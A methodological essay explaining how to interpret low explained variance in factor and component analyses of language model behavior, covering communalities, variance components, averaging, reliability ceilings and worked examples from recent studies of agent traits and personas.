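# Interpreting low explained variance in factor models of language model behavior

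## Factor models and the percentage of variance explained

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that account for the correlations among many measured variables with a smaller number of unobserved ones, called factors. It goes back to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren with good grades in one subject tended to have good grades in others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" was behind the pattern. Researchers have recently applied the same methods to large language models, treating each model as Spearman treated each pupil. Some study capability and look for a few abilities behind scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Others study behavior and look for a few tendencies, such as caution or a general disposition to act as developers intend, that could summarize how models differ.

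Both kinds of study usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in scores that the factors account for. This share is often small for behavior, possibly because the measurements are noisy, because the behaviors are separate tendencies with little in common, or because models differ in a common tendency that is real but only weakly affects any one behavior. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from the percentage alone, because of how they calculate it.

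### The data table and the factor model

The analysis starts from a table in which each row usually represents a language model and each column a behavior. A cell might hold the fraction of borderline requests that one model declined. Researchers commonly standardize each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so the total variance of p behaviors is p. They then compute the correlation between each pair of columns, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when models that score high on one behavior tend to score high on the other. These correlations form the correlation matrix, R.

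With one factor, the common factor model describes the score of model i on behavior j as

z_ij = λ_j f_i + e_ij

Here f_i is the model's position on the factor, λ_j is the behavior's loading, and e_ij is a remainder specific to that behavior. A loading measures how strongly a behavior relates to the factor. If the scores are standardized and the factors are uncorrelated, the loading is the correlation between the behavior and the factor. Each additional factor adds another term of the same kind.

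The substantive assumptions concern the remainders, which must be uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. It follows, as Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, derives, that two observed variables correlate only through the factors they share. Their correlation is the product of their loadings, summed over the factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, write the result out for a table of 60 language models and 44 tasks:

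R = ΛΛ' + Ψ

The matrix Λ has a row of loadings for each behavior, Λ' is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ has entries only on its diagonal. ΛΛ' alone therefore has to reproduce every correlation between different behaviors. Each behavior's variance of 1, which appears on the diagonal, splits into two parts. The communality is the sum of the behavior's squared loadings and gives the share of its variance that the common factors account for. The uniqueness is the remainder, which combines reliable variance specific to that behavior with measurement error.

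This model does not require high communalities. Maimon and colleagues fit theirs by principal axis factoring, which looks for the Λ and Ψ that bring ΛΛ' + Ψ as close as possible to R. Ψ can absorb any amount of variance on the diagonal, so the fit depends on the off-diagonal correlations. A one-factor model of ten behaviors has only ten loadings to match 45 correlations, so it can fail. Shalizi gives the best-known form of this test, the tetrad equation r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₄r₃₂, which any four variables must satisfy if there is a single factor. Spearman found that the school grades he studied came close to satisfying it and concluded that general intelligence must exist. Shalizi rightly calls that inference fallacious, since other arrangements of causes can produce the same correlations. But the equation does test whether one factor is enough to describe the correlations, regardless of how large the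 loadings are.

### Components, factors and three percentages

Many studies of language models use principal component analysis instead. A principal component is a weighted sum of the measured scores, with weights chosen to capture as much total variance as possible. Its eigenvalue is the variance it captures, in units of one standardized variable, and the eigenvalues of all p components add up to p. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that component analysis, read as a factor model, sets the error term to zero and so treats all variance as common. Shalizi describes the method as pure algebra, without assumptions about how the data arose. A researcher can compute components for any table of data, and no pattern of correlations could show them to be wrong.

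Beauducel and Spohn note that component scores are exactly determined and summarize the observed variables as well as any scores can, whereas many different sets of factor scores are compatible with one set of loadings. This is a good reason to prefer components for compressing a table, but explaining why behaviors correlate requires factors. *On Common Factor and Principal Component Representations of Data* notes that some experts consider the numerical differences between the two methods small in practice, although their rationales are very different. The differences are small when loadings are high but not when they are low, as the example below will show.

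The two methods give rise to three percentages. For uncorrelated factors and standardized scores they are:

- a factor's share of total variance: the sum of its squared loadings, divided by p
- a factor's share of common variance: the sum of its squared loadings, divided by the sum of all communalities
- a component's share of total variance: its eigenvalue, divided by p

The percentage of common variance and the percentage of total variance are easy to confuse, and they can differ widely. Kearns fits five factors to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and finds that one factor accounts for 72% of the common variance. In a figure caption in the same thesis, Kearns describes this as 72% of the total variance. If the five factors together accounted for half of the average task's variance, 72% of the common variance would be 36% of the total.

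Adding up the factors' percentages often shows which kind of percentage an author means. Shares of common variance add up to 100% over all the factors in the model, however little those factors explain, while shares of total variance add up to the average communality. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, the first factor analysis of language models, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) extracted three factors from the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, which add up to 82% before rounding. Kearns describes the 33% as a share of common variance, but it must be a share of total variance because the three figures add up to 82% rather than 100%.

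### Ten behaviors and one factor

Suppose a researcher measures how often models show ten behaviors that reflect caution, such as declining a borderline request, asking before deleting a file, or attaching a warning to medical advice. Suppose also that one factor accounts for all the correlations among these behaviors, that each behavior has a loading of 0.5 on that factor, and that the researcher has tested so many models that chance plays no role.

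If ten standardized behaviors each load 0.5 on a single factor, any two of them correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each has a communality of 0.5² = 0.25 and a uniqueness of 0.75. The squared loadings add up to 2.5, so the factor explains 2.5/10 = 25% of the total variance. It also explains 100% of the common variance, because there is no other factor.

The first principal component gives a third number, 32.5% of the total variance. When all correlations are equal, this component weights the ten behaviors equally and its eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25. The 7.5 points above the factor's 25% are unique variance, because a sum of ten scores includes some of the variance specific to each, in this case a tenth of the 75% that the factor leaves unexplained. The correlation between each behavior and the component is also inflated, at 0.57 instead of 0.5. In simulations, de Winter and Dodou also found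 that nonzero loadings were higher in component analysis than in common factor analysis.

If p behaviors all have the same loading λ, the factor accounts for λ² of the total variance and the first principal component accounts for λ² + (1 − λ²)/p. With loadings of 0.5, the factor's share is 25% regardless of the number of behaviors, but the component's share is 43.75% with four behaviors and 25.75% with 100. Adding behaviors with the same loading therefore lowers the component's percentage, although nothing about the models or the factor has changed. Even if ten behaviors are unrelated, the first component accounts for 10% of the total variance. With ten behaviors and loadings of 0.9, the two methods almost agree, at 81% for the factor and 82.9% for the component, so the choice between them matters more for weakly related behaviors than for capability tests.

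In this example the one-factor model is exactly true, yet it leaves 75% of the total variance unexplained. Among models with the same position on the factor, the ten behaviors are uncorrelated, so there is no second dimension to find. Each of the nine components after the first explains the same 7.5% of the variance. A rule that adds components until they explain 85% of the total variance would nevertheless keep eight of the ten. Maimon and colleagues used an 85% threshold, together with a rule about the size of eigenvalues, to settle on eight factors for their 44 tasks. *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2009), a set of lecture notes, questions such thresholds, saying that why anyone should need 50% of the variance and not 40% or 60% "is honestly something I've never understood". Researchers have better ways to choose the number of factors, none of which requires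 a fixed share of the variance.

The unexplained 75% might be mostly noise that would vanish with more prompts per behavior, or mostly stable habits, as when a model reliably asks before deleting files but is otherwise reckless. The factor model includes both in the uniqueness. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know the reliability of each score, which is the share of its variance that would reappear if the measurement were repeated.

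A factor model can also explain much of the variance and still fit the correlations poorly. The three factors of Burnell and colleagues explained 82% of the total variance, but the model's comparative fit index, which measures improvement over a model with no correlations, was 0.70, below the conventional minimum of 0.90. Its root-mean-square error of approximation, a measure of misfit, was 0.26, above the conventional maximum of 0.10. The researchers had expected poor values from a sample of 29 language models, so these numbers are weak evidence against the three abilities they describe. Even so, the percentage of variance explained, whether high or low, does not show how well a model fits.

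### Why capability benchmarks are a misleading yardstick

Readers used to research on capability will find 25% disappointing. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied principal axis factoring to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the total variance. The loadings range from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The ten squared loadings average 0.75, which matches the formula. The implied correlation between those two benchmarks is 0.943 × 0.768, or about 0.72, compared with 0.25 in the caution example.

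Other batteries give similar figures. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance. Kearns cites 65.6% from Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, and about 80% for the first component from Ruan and colleagues' work on 77 models. The highest figure is from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), where the first component explains 90% of the total variance across five benchmarks and 19 models. Krakauer puts the usual figure for human test batteries at 40% to 60%, and the human general factor is among the best-replicated findings in psychology.

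Burnell and colleagues' largest factor, at 33%, looks like an exception mostly because they rotated their three factors. Rotation redistributes variance among factors to make them easier to interpret and leaves the fit unchanged. Their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, which implies that the unrotated first component explains at least 58% of the total variance.

The capability figures are so high partly because of which models are in the tables. Human test-takers are roughly a sample from a population, whereas language models, as Krakauer observes, are a sequence of products, each built to improve on the last, so early ones are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. The models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers optimize for known benchmarks. Progress over time cannot be the whole explanation, because the first component still explained 92% of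 the variance in four benchmarks among eight models released within about a year. It explained 64% among the newest models in the data, though there were only four of them.

Model size is another influence shared across tasks. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after an adjustment for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns also treats the dominant factor as a proxy for size, but the results support this less well. When the analysis took size into account and put the scores on a logistic scale, the dominant factor split into factors with 41% and 36% of the common variance. But changing the scale alone produced nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the 72% depended heavily on the scale used for the task scores.

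The choice of tests also affects the percentage. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75% partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on cognitive tasks adapted from human testing, and the first component explained only 39% of the standardized variance. Noise is an unlikely reason, since all but one of the reliabilities were 0.87 or higher. The component was still strongly related to model size, correlating at 0.80 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

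There is little reason to expect one factor to explain as much of the variance in behavior as it does in benchmark scores. Developers want every benchmark score to go up, and larger models with more training tend to score higher on nearly all of them. It is hard to name a comparable pressure that would move refusals, flattery, hedging and acceptance of correction in the same direction at a similar rate. For a caution factor to explain 75% of the variance, typical loadings would have to be about 0.87, which would make the separate behaviors close to interchangeable.

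Behavioral percentages can also be high. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), the first component explains 60.2% of the total variance across 37 alignment behaviors and 24 models, using scores that were not adjusted for differences in capability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.063 between alignment evaluations after removing those differences. If all loadings were equal, that would correspond to a factor that explains about 6% of the total variance.

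## Which variation is being explained

Explained variance is a share of some total, and researchers set that total by choosing which scores to average, rescale or leave out before the factor analysis. For example, in one large study of AI agents, factors that explain 78% of the variance in the analyzed table account for only about 14% of the variation among the individual runs used to build it.

### The sources of variation in a score

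Suppose a researcher gives the same 50 borderline requests to many models, repeats each request several times, and grades every answer for caution. The score of model i on request j in run r is then

y_ijr = μ + m_i + q_j + (mq)_ij + e_ijr

Here μ is the overall average. The model effect m_i is positive for a model that is more cautious than others in general, and the item effect q_j is positive for a request that makes most models cautious. The model-by-item interaction (mq)_ij is what remains of a model's typical answer to one request after accounting for those two effects, as when a generally permissive model is strict about medication. The last term is the difference between one run and that typical answer. If the effects are independent, their variances add up:

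total variance = σ²_model + σ²_item + σ²_model×item + σ²_run

Psychometricians call this approach generalizability theory. It replaces the single error term of classical test theory with separate components for sources such as raters, items and occasions (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025).

Estimating the interaction and the run component separately requires repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs of every combination because one run isn't enough to distinguish the highest-order interaction from noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that if the variance from random text generation isn't measured, it ends up in the components for models and prompts.

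The between-model share of variance depends on what else varies in the study. In the same paper, when the scores measured the originality of creative responses, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance and the prompt for 36%. In *Stable Personas* (2026), where models played assigned characters that differed in intensity, the character accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and the model for 0.3%. The models still differed noticeably, with average self-reports for moderate-intensity characters ranging from 15.7 for Claude to 22.1 for GPT-OSS, but these differences were small compared with those between characters.

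Explained variance also depends on how the score is defined. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) measured how a series of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts shifts a model's next verdict, and found that the model accounted for 2.6% of the variance in these shifts and the test item for 6.6%. Each shift is the difference from the same model's verdict without that history, which removes any general tendency to say "no". The 2.6% therefore reflects only differences in how susceptible models are to earlier verdicts.

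### What averaging, standardizing and selection remove

Factor analyses of language models usually start from average scores. Suppose that, in the caution example, models account for 10% of the variance in single scores, requests for 45%, their interaction for 20% and repeated runs for 25%. The researcher averages each model's scores over the 50 requests, running each request once per model.

| Source of variation | Variance of single scores | Variance of averages over 50 requests |
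|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 10 |
| Request | 45 | 0 |
| Model-by-request interaction | 20 | 0.4 |
| Repeated run | 25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 10.9 |

The requests contribute nothing to differences between the averages, because every model answered the same ones. Averaging also divides the interaction variance and the run variance by 50. As a result, models account for 92% of the variance in the averages, compared with 10% of the variance in single scores, even though their behavior is the same. A caution factor that explained 25% of the variance in such averages would explain about 2.7% of the variance in single scores.

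*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random components, such as items, prompt variants and repeated runs, from fixed choices, such as the temperature setting or the scoring method. Averaging within one design shrinks only the random components, so the effects of the fixed choices remain. If a single judge model grades all the answers and scores one developer's style higher, a thousand more requests will not remove that bias from the averages.

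Averaging can also raise the percentage that a factor explains. Suppose each request has its own column, and the interaction follows no pattern across requests. Any two requests then correlate across models at 10/(10 + 20 + 25), or 0.18, and a single factor explains 18% of the total variance. If the researcher first averages the requests in groups of ten, the groups correlate at 10/(10 + 2 + 2.5), or 0.69, and the factor explains 69%. Both figures come from the same answers, but the second describes averages over ten requests rather than reactions to individual ones.

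Standardizing the columns makes a behavior on which models range from 1% to 3% count as much as one on which they range from 5% to 95%, so the table no longer shows how much models differ. Researchers can also standardize within each model, which removes differences in level between models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) keeps these differences in a study where seven models scored the same texts. Systematic differences between the models made up 33.4% of the variance in the raw scores, the remaining disagreement about particular texts made up 32.2%, and differences among the texts that the models agreed on made up the other 34.4%. Removing the differences in level would raise the share the models agreed on to about 52% of the remaining variance.

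Leaving out columns also changes the total. If models hardly differ on a behavior, the differences between their averages are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with the other columns. Such a column adds 1 to the total variance and almost nothing to the explained part. Suppose ten behaviors load 0.5 on one factor and ten other columns are pure noise. The factor then explains 12.5% of the total variance, and leaving out the noise columns raises its share to 25%.

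### From 345,667 agent runs to six factors

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took all of these steps in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 trajectories, records of the steps an AI agent takes on a task such as repairing software or searching the web. After excluding unsuitable records, they sampled at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task category and harness (the software through which a model uses its tools). This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, 12 task categories and 50 harnesses.

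The researchers described each trajectory with 318 features. The language model GPT-OSS-120B labeled every step with behaviors such as planning, reasoning or executing, and 211 "functional" features record how often each behavior occurs, when it occurs and what follows it. The other 107 features are linguistic and all come from LIWC-22, a program that mainly counts words in categories such as pronouns, negations and polite expressions.

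Not all models had worked on the same tasks, so averaging alone would not have removed the differences between tasks. Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of each task and harness on every feature and subtracted it. The total variance after this step excludes the effects that tasks and harnesses have on models in general. It still includes model-by-task interactions, such as when a model plans at length in software work but not in dialogue.

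Three filters then reduced the list of features:

- Stability within a task: the researchers split the trajectories of each model on each task into random halves and correlated the two sets of averages. With a correction for the halved sample, 179 features reached the required 0.70.
- Consistency across tasks: the differences between models on one task had to correlate at 0.30 or more, on average, with the differences on other tasks. Of the 179 features, 118 met this condition.
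- Differences between models: the intraclass correlation, σ²_model/(σ²_model + σ²_within), had to be at least 0.10. It gives the share of adjusted trajectory-level variance that lies between models, and 79 features passed.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the remaining 31 functional and 48 linguistic features over all of each model's trajectories, standardized the averages and ran a separate factor analysis on each set. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds those from random data of the same size. Two functional factors, named planful and deliberate, explain 43% and 35% of the variance, or 78% together. Four linguistic factors, named talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist, explain 28%, 19%, 17% and 7%, or 71% together.

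These are shares of the variance among model averages on the quarter of the original features that passed the filters. The filters are reasonable when searching for traits, because a behavior that appears in only one task or hardly differs between models is a poor candidate. But they also remove most of the evidence against a simple structure. Zhao and colleagues report that intraclass correlations were concentrated near zero, so the typical candidate feature barely distinguishes one model from another.

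The remaining features overlap, which raises the percentage further. By my count, 19 of the 31 functional features measure how often planning or reasoning occurs, either overall, in a particular third of the trajectory, or right after some other behavior. A model that plans at most steps will score high on nearly all the planning features. As this overlap would lead us to expect, the planning features load on one factor and the reasoning features on another. The linguistic features overlap in much the same way, with separate columns for total pronouns, personal pronouns and the word "I".

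The functional labels are also rough. A human also annotated 56 steps, and agreement beyond chance was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B marked planning in 22 of these steps, and the human marked it in 11. Random labeling errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of trajectories. But if GPT-OSS-120B regularly mislabeled one developer's phrasing as planning, the error would recur across runs and tasks and distinguish models, so it could pass all three filters.

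### Converting the percentage back to single runs

A feature's communality is the share of variance in its model averages that the factors explain. Its intraclass correlation is the share of trajectory-level variance that lies between models. Multiplying the two gives the approximate share of trajectory-level variance that the factors explain. For a feature with an intraclass correlation at the cutoff of 0.10 and a communality of 0.78, that share is 0.10 × 0.78, or about 8%.

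Most of the selected features are above the cutoff, and their communalities vary widely. These are some of the values Zhao and colleagues report, with the products added:

| Feature | Intraclass correlation | Communality | Share of adjusted trajectory-level variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "we" | 0.49 | 0.87 | 43% |
| Number of different behaviors per step | 0.33 | 0.92 | 30% |
| Frequency of reasoning | 0.28 | 0.99 | 28% |
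| Planning right after an evaluation | 0.14 | 0.94 | 13% |
| Negations | 0.14 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Frequency of reflection | 0.12 | 0.35 | 4% |
| Executing right after planning | 0.11 | 0.17 | 2% |
| Average of the 31 functional features | 0.17 | 0.78 | 14% |
| Average of the 48 linguistic features | 0.23 | 0.71 | 17% |

The conversion assumes that the factors explain the same share of the true differences between models as of the differences between the models' averages. This is nearly right here because, with around 350 trajectories per model, the averages contain little run-to-run noise, although some models have far fewer trajectories. The products would be smaller if the total still included the effects of tasks and harnesses.

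The 78% figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how two models will typically differ over hundreds of runs. The factors can be expected to help much less in predicting how much planning the next run will contain, where something like the 14% figure applies. Human behavior is fairly similar in this respect. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites work by Fleeson in which differences between people typically made up only 20% to 40% of the variance in how strongly they expressed personality traits from one occasion to the next.

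The absolutist factor, the smallest of the six, needs more caution than the others. A model scores high on it if it often uses negations and words such as "always" and "never". Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure twelve times, leaving out one task category each time, and compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two factors have proportional loadings. Both functional factors reappeared every time with a coefficient of at least 0.97. The absolutist factor averaged 0.91, but its coefficient fell to 0.76 without the science tasks and to 0.61 without software engineering, and it had no counterpart without dialogue tasks.

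Judging by the published factor scores, just three models (Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B) also supply nearly half of the variance along this factor. The factor explains 7% of the variance in model averages, which corresponds to about 1% of the adjusted variance among trajectories. A factor that small could still be stable, so this one's changing loadings and reliance on three models are better reasons to doubt it than its size.

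### Questionnaires and word ratings

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave 244 models from 49 families a questionnaire on the Big Five, five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe human personality. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total score variance. The researchers conclude that such questionnaires do not capture meaningful differences between language models.

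This 3% is not comparable to the 78% for agents, because its calculation does not yet include any factors. It is more like the intraclass correlations of Zhao and colleagues, and it is below their cutoff of 0.10. That comparison is also only approximate, because they had already removed task and harness effects from their total.

A factor analysis of the same questionnaire could still produce a very high percentage. Zierahn and colleagues found correlations of 0.92 or more among four of the five traits. If the models' average scores on those four traits correlate that strongly, a single factor explains at least 92% of the variance in the averages. But if the 3% applies equally to all four traits, this factor would account for less than 3% of the total score variance. The four traits would rise and fall together across models, but not by much.

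Models can differ in how they respond to particular items even when the model effect is small. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) studied this by having 10 open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, concrete or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, producing 74.9 million ratings. They analyzed the ratings using the four components introduced above, with words as the items.

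On average, 32.1% of the variance came from differences among words that the models agreed on. Kriegmair and Wulff call this component "Trait", although it describes what the models have in common. The model-by-word interaction contributed 16.9%. The remaining 51% or so combines run-to-run noise with each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, a form of response bias. The interaction's share ranged from 4.8% on the scale for how positive a word is to 34.0% on the scale for its association with gender.

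The interaction is far larger than chance would produce. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without any interaction and fitted the same statistical model, the estimated interaction never reached 0.033% of the variance. The interaction also has some structure, since a model's peculiar ratings on one scale could be predicted from its peculiar ratings on the other 13. These predictions explained on average 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as predictions from other models' ratings. Every scale used a fixed prompt, so the five repetitions can show that a peculiarity recurs under the same wording, but not that it would persist under different wording.

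Averaging each scale over thousands of words to get one score per model would hide most of this variation. The word effects would cancel out, the interaction would shrink to almost nothing, and mainly the tendency to rate high or low would remain. A factor analysis of those averages might explain a large share of their variance, but it would miss the 16.9% that Kriegmair and Wulff regard as individuality. For personality questionnaires, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) finds that a directional response bias dominates the differences between models.

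### Personas inside one model

Other researchers look for dimensions within a single model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the personas that a model can adopt when prompted to. They analyzed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B separately.

In one part of the study, the researchers compiled 240 traits, such as "methodical" or "flippant". They prompted the model both to show each trait and to suppress it, and a judge model rated how strongly the responses expressed it. To get a vector for each trait, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, and subtracted the average for suppressed responses from the average for expressed ones. Explaining 70% of the variance in these vectors took 4 principal components in Gemma, 4 in Qwen and 7 in Llama. For vectors based on roles, such as "consultant" or "ghost",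 it took 4, 8 and 19, respectively.

The 70% describes a different kind of variation from the 71% that Zhao and colleagues report for language. In the agent study, each row of the table is one of 80 models, and the variance comes from differences between them. In the persona study, each row is a trait or role that one model expresses on instruction, so differences between models contribute nothing. Lu and colleagues also removed variation unrelated to personas by averaging over many responses and, for the roles, discarding those that did not express the role well enough.

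Lu and colleagues measured activations on 18,777 responses from a dataset of real conversations and found that the components of role space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. They suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

Unlike the percentages for trajectories, the persona percentages cannot be converted by multiplication into percentages for differences between models, because a dimension that varies widely among personas can vary little among models. The first component in role space runs from fantastical characters to roles that resemble a helpful assistant, and it is similar in all three models. Without instructions to play a character, the models' activations lay only about 3% of the component's range from the assistant end. Developers train their models to occupy this end, so the dimension that best separates the characters a model can play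 may barely separate one model's default behavior from another's.

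## Measurement noise and the ceiling it sets

Part of the variation in a table of scores is noise, which would change at random if researchers tested the same models again. Common factors cannot explain this noise, so the reliability of the scores limits the percentage of total variance that the factors can explain. If, on average, half of a score's variance is noise, even a perfect set of factors would explain only 50% of the total.

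### Why error lowers the percentage

A model's score on a behavior is the sum of a true score and an error:

x_ij = t_ij + e_ij

The true score t_ij is the average that model i would reach on behavior j over endless repetitions of the measurement. Reliability is the true scores' share of the variance across models:

ρ_j = σ²_true / (σ²_true + σ²_error)

If the errors are random, they are unrelated to the true scores and to the errors on other behaviors. They then add to the variance of each score without adding to the covariance between scores, so the observed correlation between behaviors j and k is smaller than the true one:

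r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_j ρ_k)

Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation, and it can be large in practice. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated 200 people taking two tests of self-control with realistic amounts of noise, and a true correlation of 0.78 shrank to 0.33. Testing more people would not have reduced the shrinkage. It would only have made the estimate of the shrunken value more precise.

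Measurement error multiplies a behavior's loading by √ρ_j and its communality by ρ_j, where ρ_j is the behavior's reliability. Factors can explain at most all of the true-score variance, so a behavior's communality cannot exceed its reliability. The share of total variance that the factors explain, averaged over behaviors, therefore cannot exceed the average reliability.

Suppose each of ten caution scores has a reliability of 0.4, and one factor accounts for 60% of the reliable variance in each. The factor then explains 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the total variance, when the ceiling is 40%. Its loadings are 0.49, whereas they would be 0.77 if the scores had no measurement error.

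The researcher can raise the ceiling by running the whole test several times and averaging. Averaging K independent runs divides the error variance by K, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_K = Kρ_1 / (1 + (K − 1)ρ_1)

With five runs, reliability rises from 0.4 to 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77, and the factor's share of total variance rises to 46%, even though the models are the same.

| Runs averaged | Reliability | Factor | Reliable but specific | Error |
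|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 24% | 16% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues also used the Spearman–Brown formula, with K = 2, to correct for halved samples in their stability filter. A feature whose halves correlated at 0.54 therefore just reached their cutoff of 0.70.

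A raw percentage of explained variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the measurements are. A factor that explains 25% of the total variance accounts for 62.5% of the reliable variance if the average reliability is 0.4, but only 28% if it is 0.9. The same is true of correlations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports an average correlation of 0.107 among alignment evaluations before adjusting for capability. This would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.27 if the evaluations had reliabilities of 0.4, and about 0.13 if they had reliabilities of 0.8.

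Principal components can exceed the ceiling because they include error. In the single-run example, the first component explains 31.6% of the total variance, compared with the factor's 24%.

### Which repetition removes which noise

Tests of language models have several sources of noise, and repeating one part of the test may leave the others untouched.

| Source | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
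| Random text generation | A model declines a request in one run and accepts it in the next | Runs |
| Prompt wording | One model becomes stricter when a request is phrased as a question | Wordings |
| Choice of items | The requests include many about medication, where one model is unusually strict | Items |
| Judge error | A judge model mistakes one developer's polite style for caution | Judges |

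These sources lower correlations only if they affect models differently. A judge that is equally strict with every model shifts a whole column of scores without changing the correlations.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* examines a safety benchmark on which three judge models graded responses from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average safety score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording and repeated runs each accounted for less than 0.5%. The 43.8% comes from differences in the judges' overall strictness, which cancel out when the same judges grade every model. The 16.7% is more worrying for a factor analysis because it could include a judge's preference for one model's answers.

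The estimated effect of prompt wording can depend heavily on which prompts count as versions of the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same paper attributes 2.7% of the variance to wording, based on four prompts. Including a fifth prompt would have raised the share related to wording to 70%. That prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. The paper reasonably excludes it because it changed the answer format.

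In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) propose a rule for such decisions. Researchers should separately analyze settings that are part of the reported result, as in "accuracy with two examples", and average over those that are not, such as the order of the answer options. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples in the prompt and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings would have hidden this reversal. By the same rule, a study that distinguishes caution in conversation from caution in agent tasks should give each its own column.

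Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking's test–retest reliability on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% through the chat interface. These figures describe one system's consistency. If every model were that consistent but all behaved alike, the reliability of differences between models would still be low.

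Psychologists have had this problem when measuring people. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge and colleagues studied laboratory tasks that produce an effect in nearly everyone but distinguish poorly between individuals. Rouder and colleagues estimate that, in 24 data sets from such tasks, the standard deviation of single-trial noise was typically eight times that of the true differences between people. Language models can be similarly hard to tell apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that differences between systems accounted for about 4.5% of the variance in judges' scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and only 2.8% among ten current frontier models.

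### What a single run cannot show

When each request had its own column in the earlier caution example, one factor explained 18% of the total variance: 10 units out of 55, with the model-by-request interaction contributing 20 and repeated runs 25. With only one run per request, a researcher could not have separated the 20 from the 25, and would have seen 45 units of unexplained variance that fit very different accounts:

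- If all 45 units were run-to-run noise, reliability would be 0.18 and the factor would explain all of the reliable variance.
- If all 45 units were interaction, reliability would be 1 and the factor would explain 18% of the reliable variance. The rest would consist of stable reactions to particular requests.
- With the actual split of 20 and 25, reliability is 0.55 and the factor explains a third of the reliable variance.

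A second run would distinguish these cases. Across many models, scores on the same request in the two runs would correlate at 0.18, 1 or 0.55, depending on the case.

The second run must be a real repetition, however. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeated calls to judge models initially returned the same text because the service had stored the first response and sent it again. This would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent. The study also repeated only the judging, so chance differences between a system's answers to the same question remain in the system-by-item interaction.

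Repeated runs are useful for estimating noise but often an inefficient way to reduce it. In the caution example, averages over 50 requests run once each had a reliability of 0.92. Using the same 50 answers per model for ten requests, run five times each, gives 10/(10 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.80, because the interaction averages out over only ten requests. *Ask Which, Not How Good* likewise finds that a single run is best at every budget it considers, with the remaining calls used for more items and judges. A sensible plan is to repeat a small part of the test to estimate the noise and use most of the budget for new items.

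### Why adding items can stop helping

New items do not remove every error. If n_i items, n_j judges and n_r runs contribute to each model's average, the error variance is

σ²_model×item/n_i + σ²_model×judge/n_j + σ²_model×item×judge/(n_i n_j) + σ²_run/(n_i n_j n_r)

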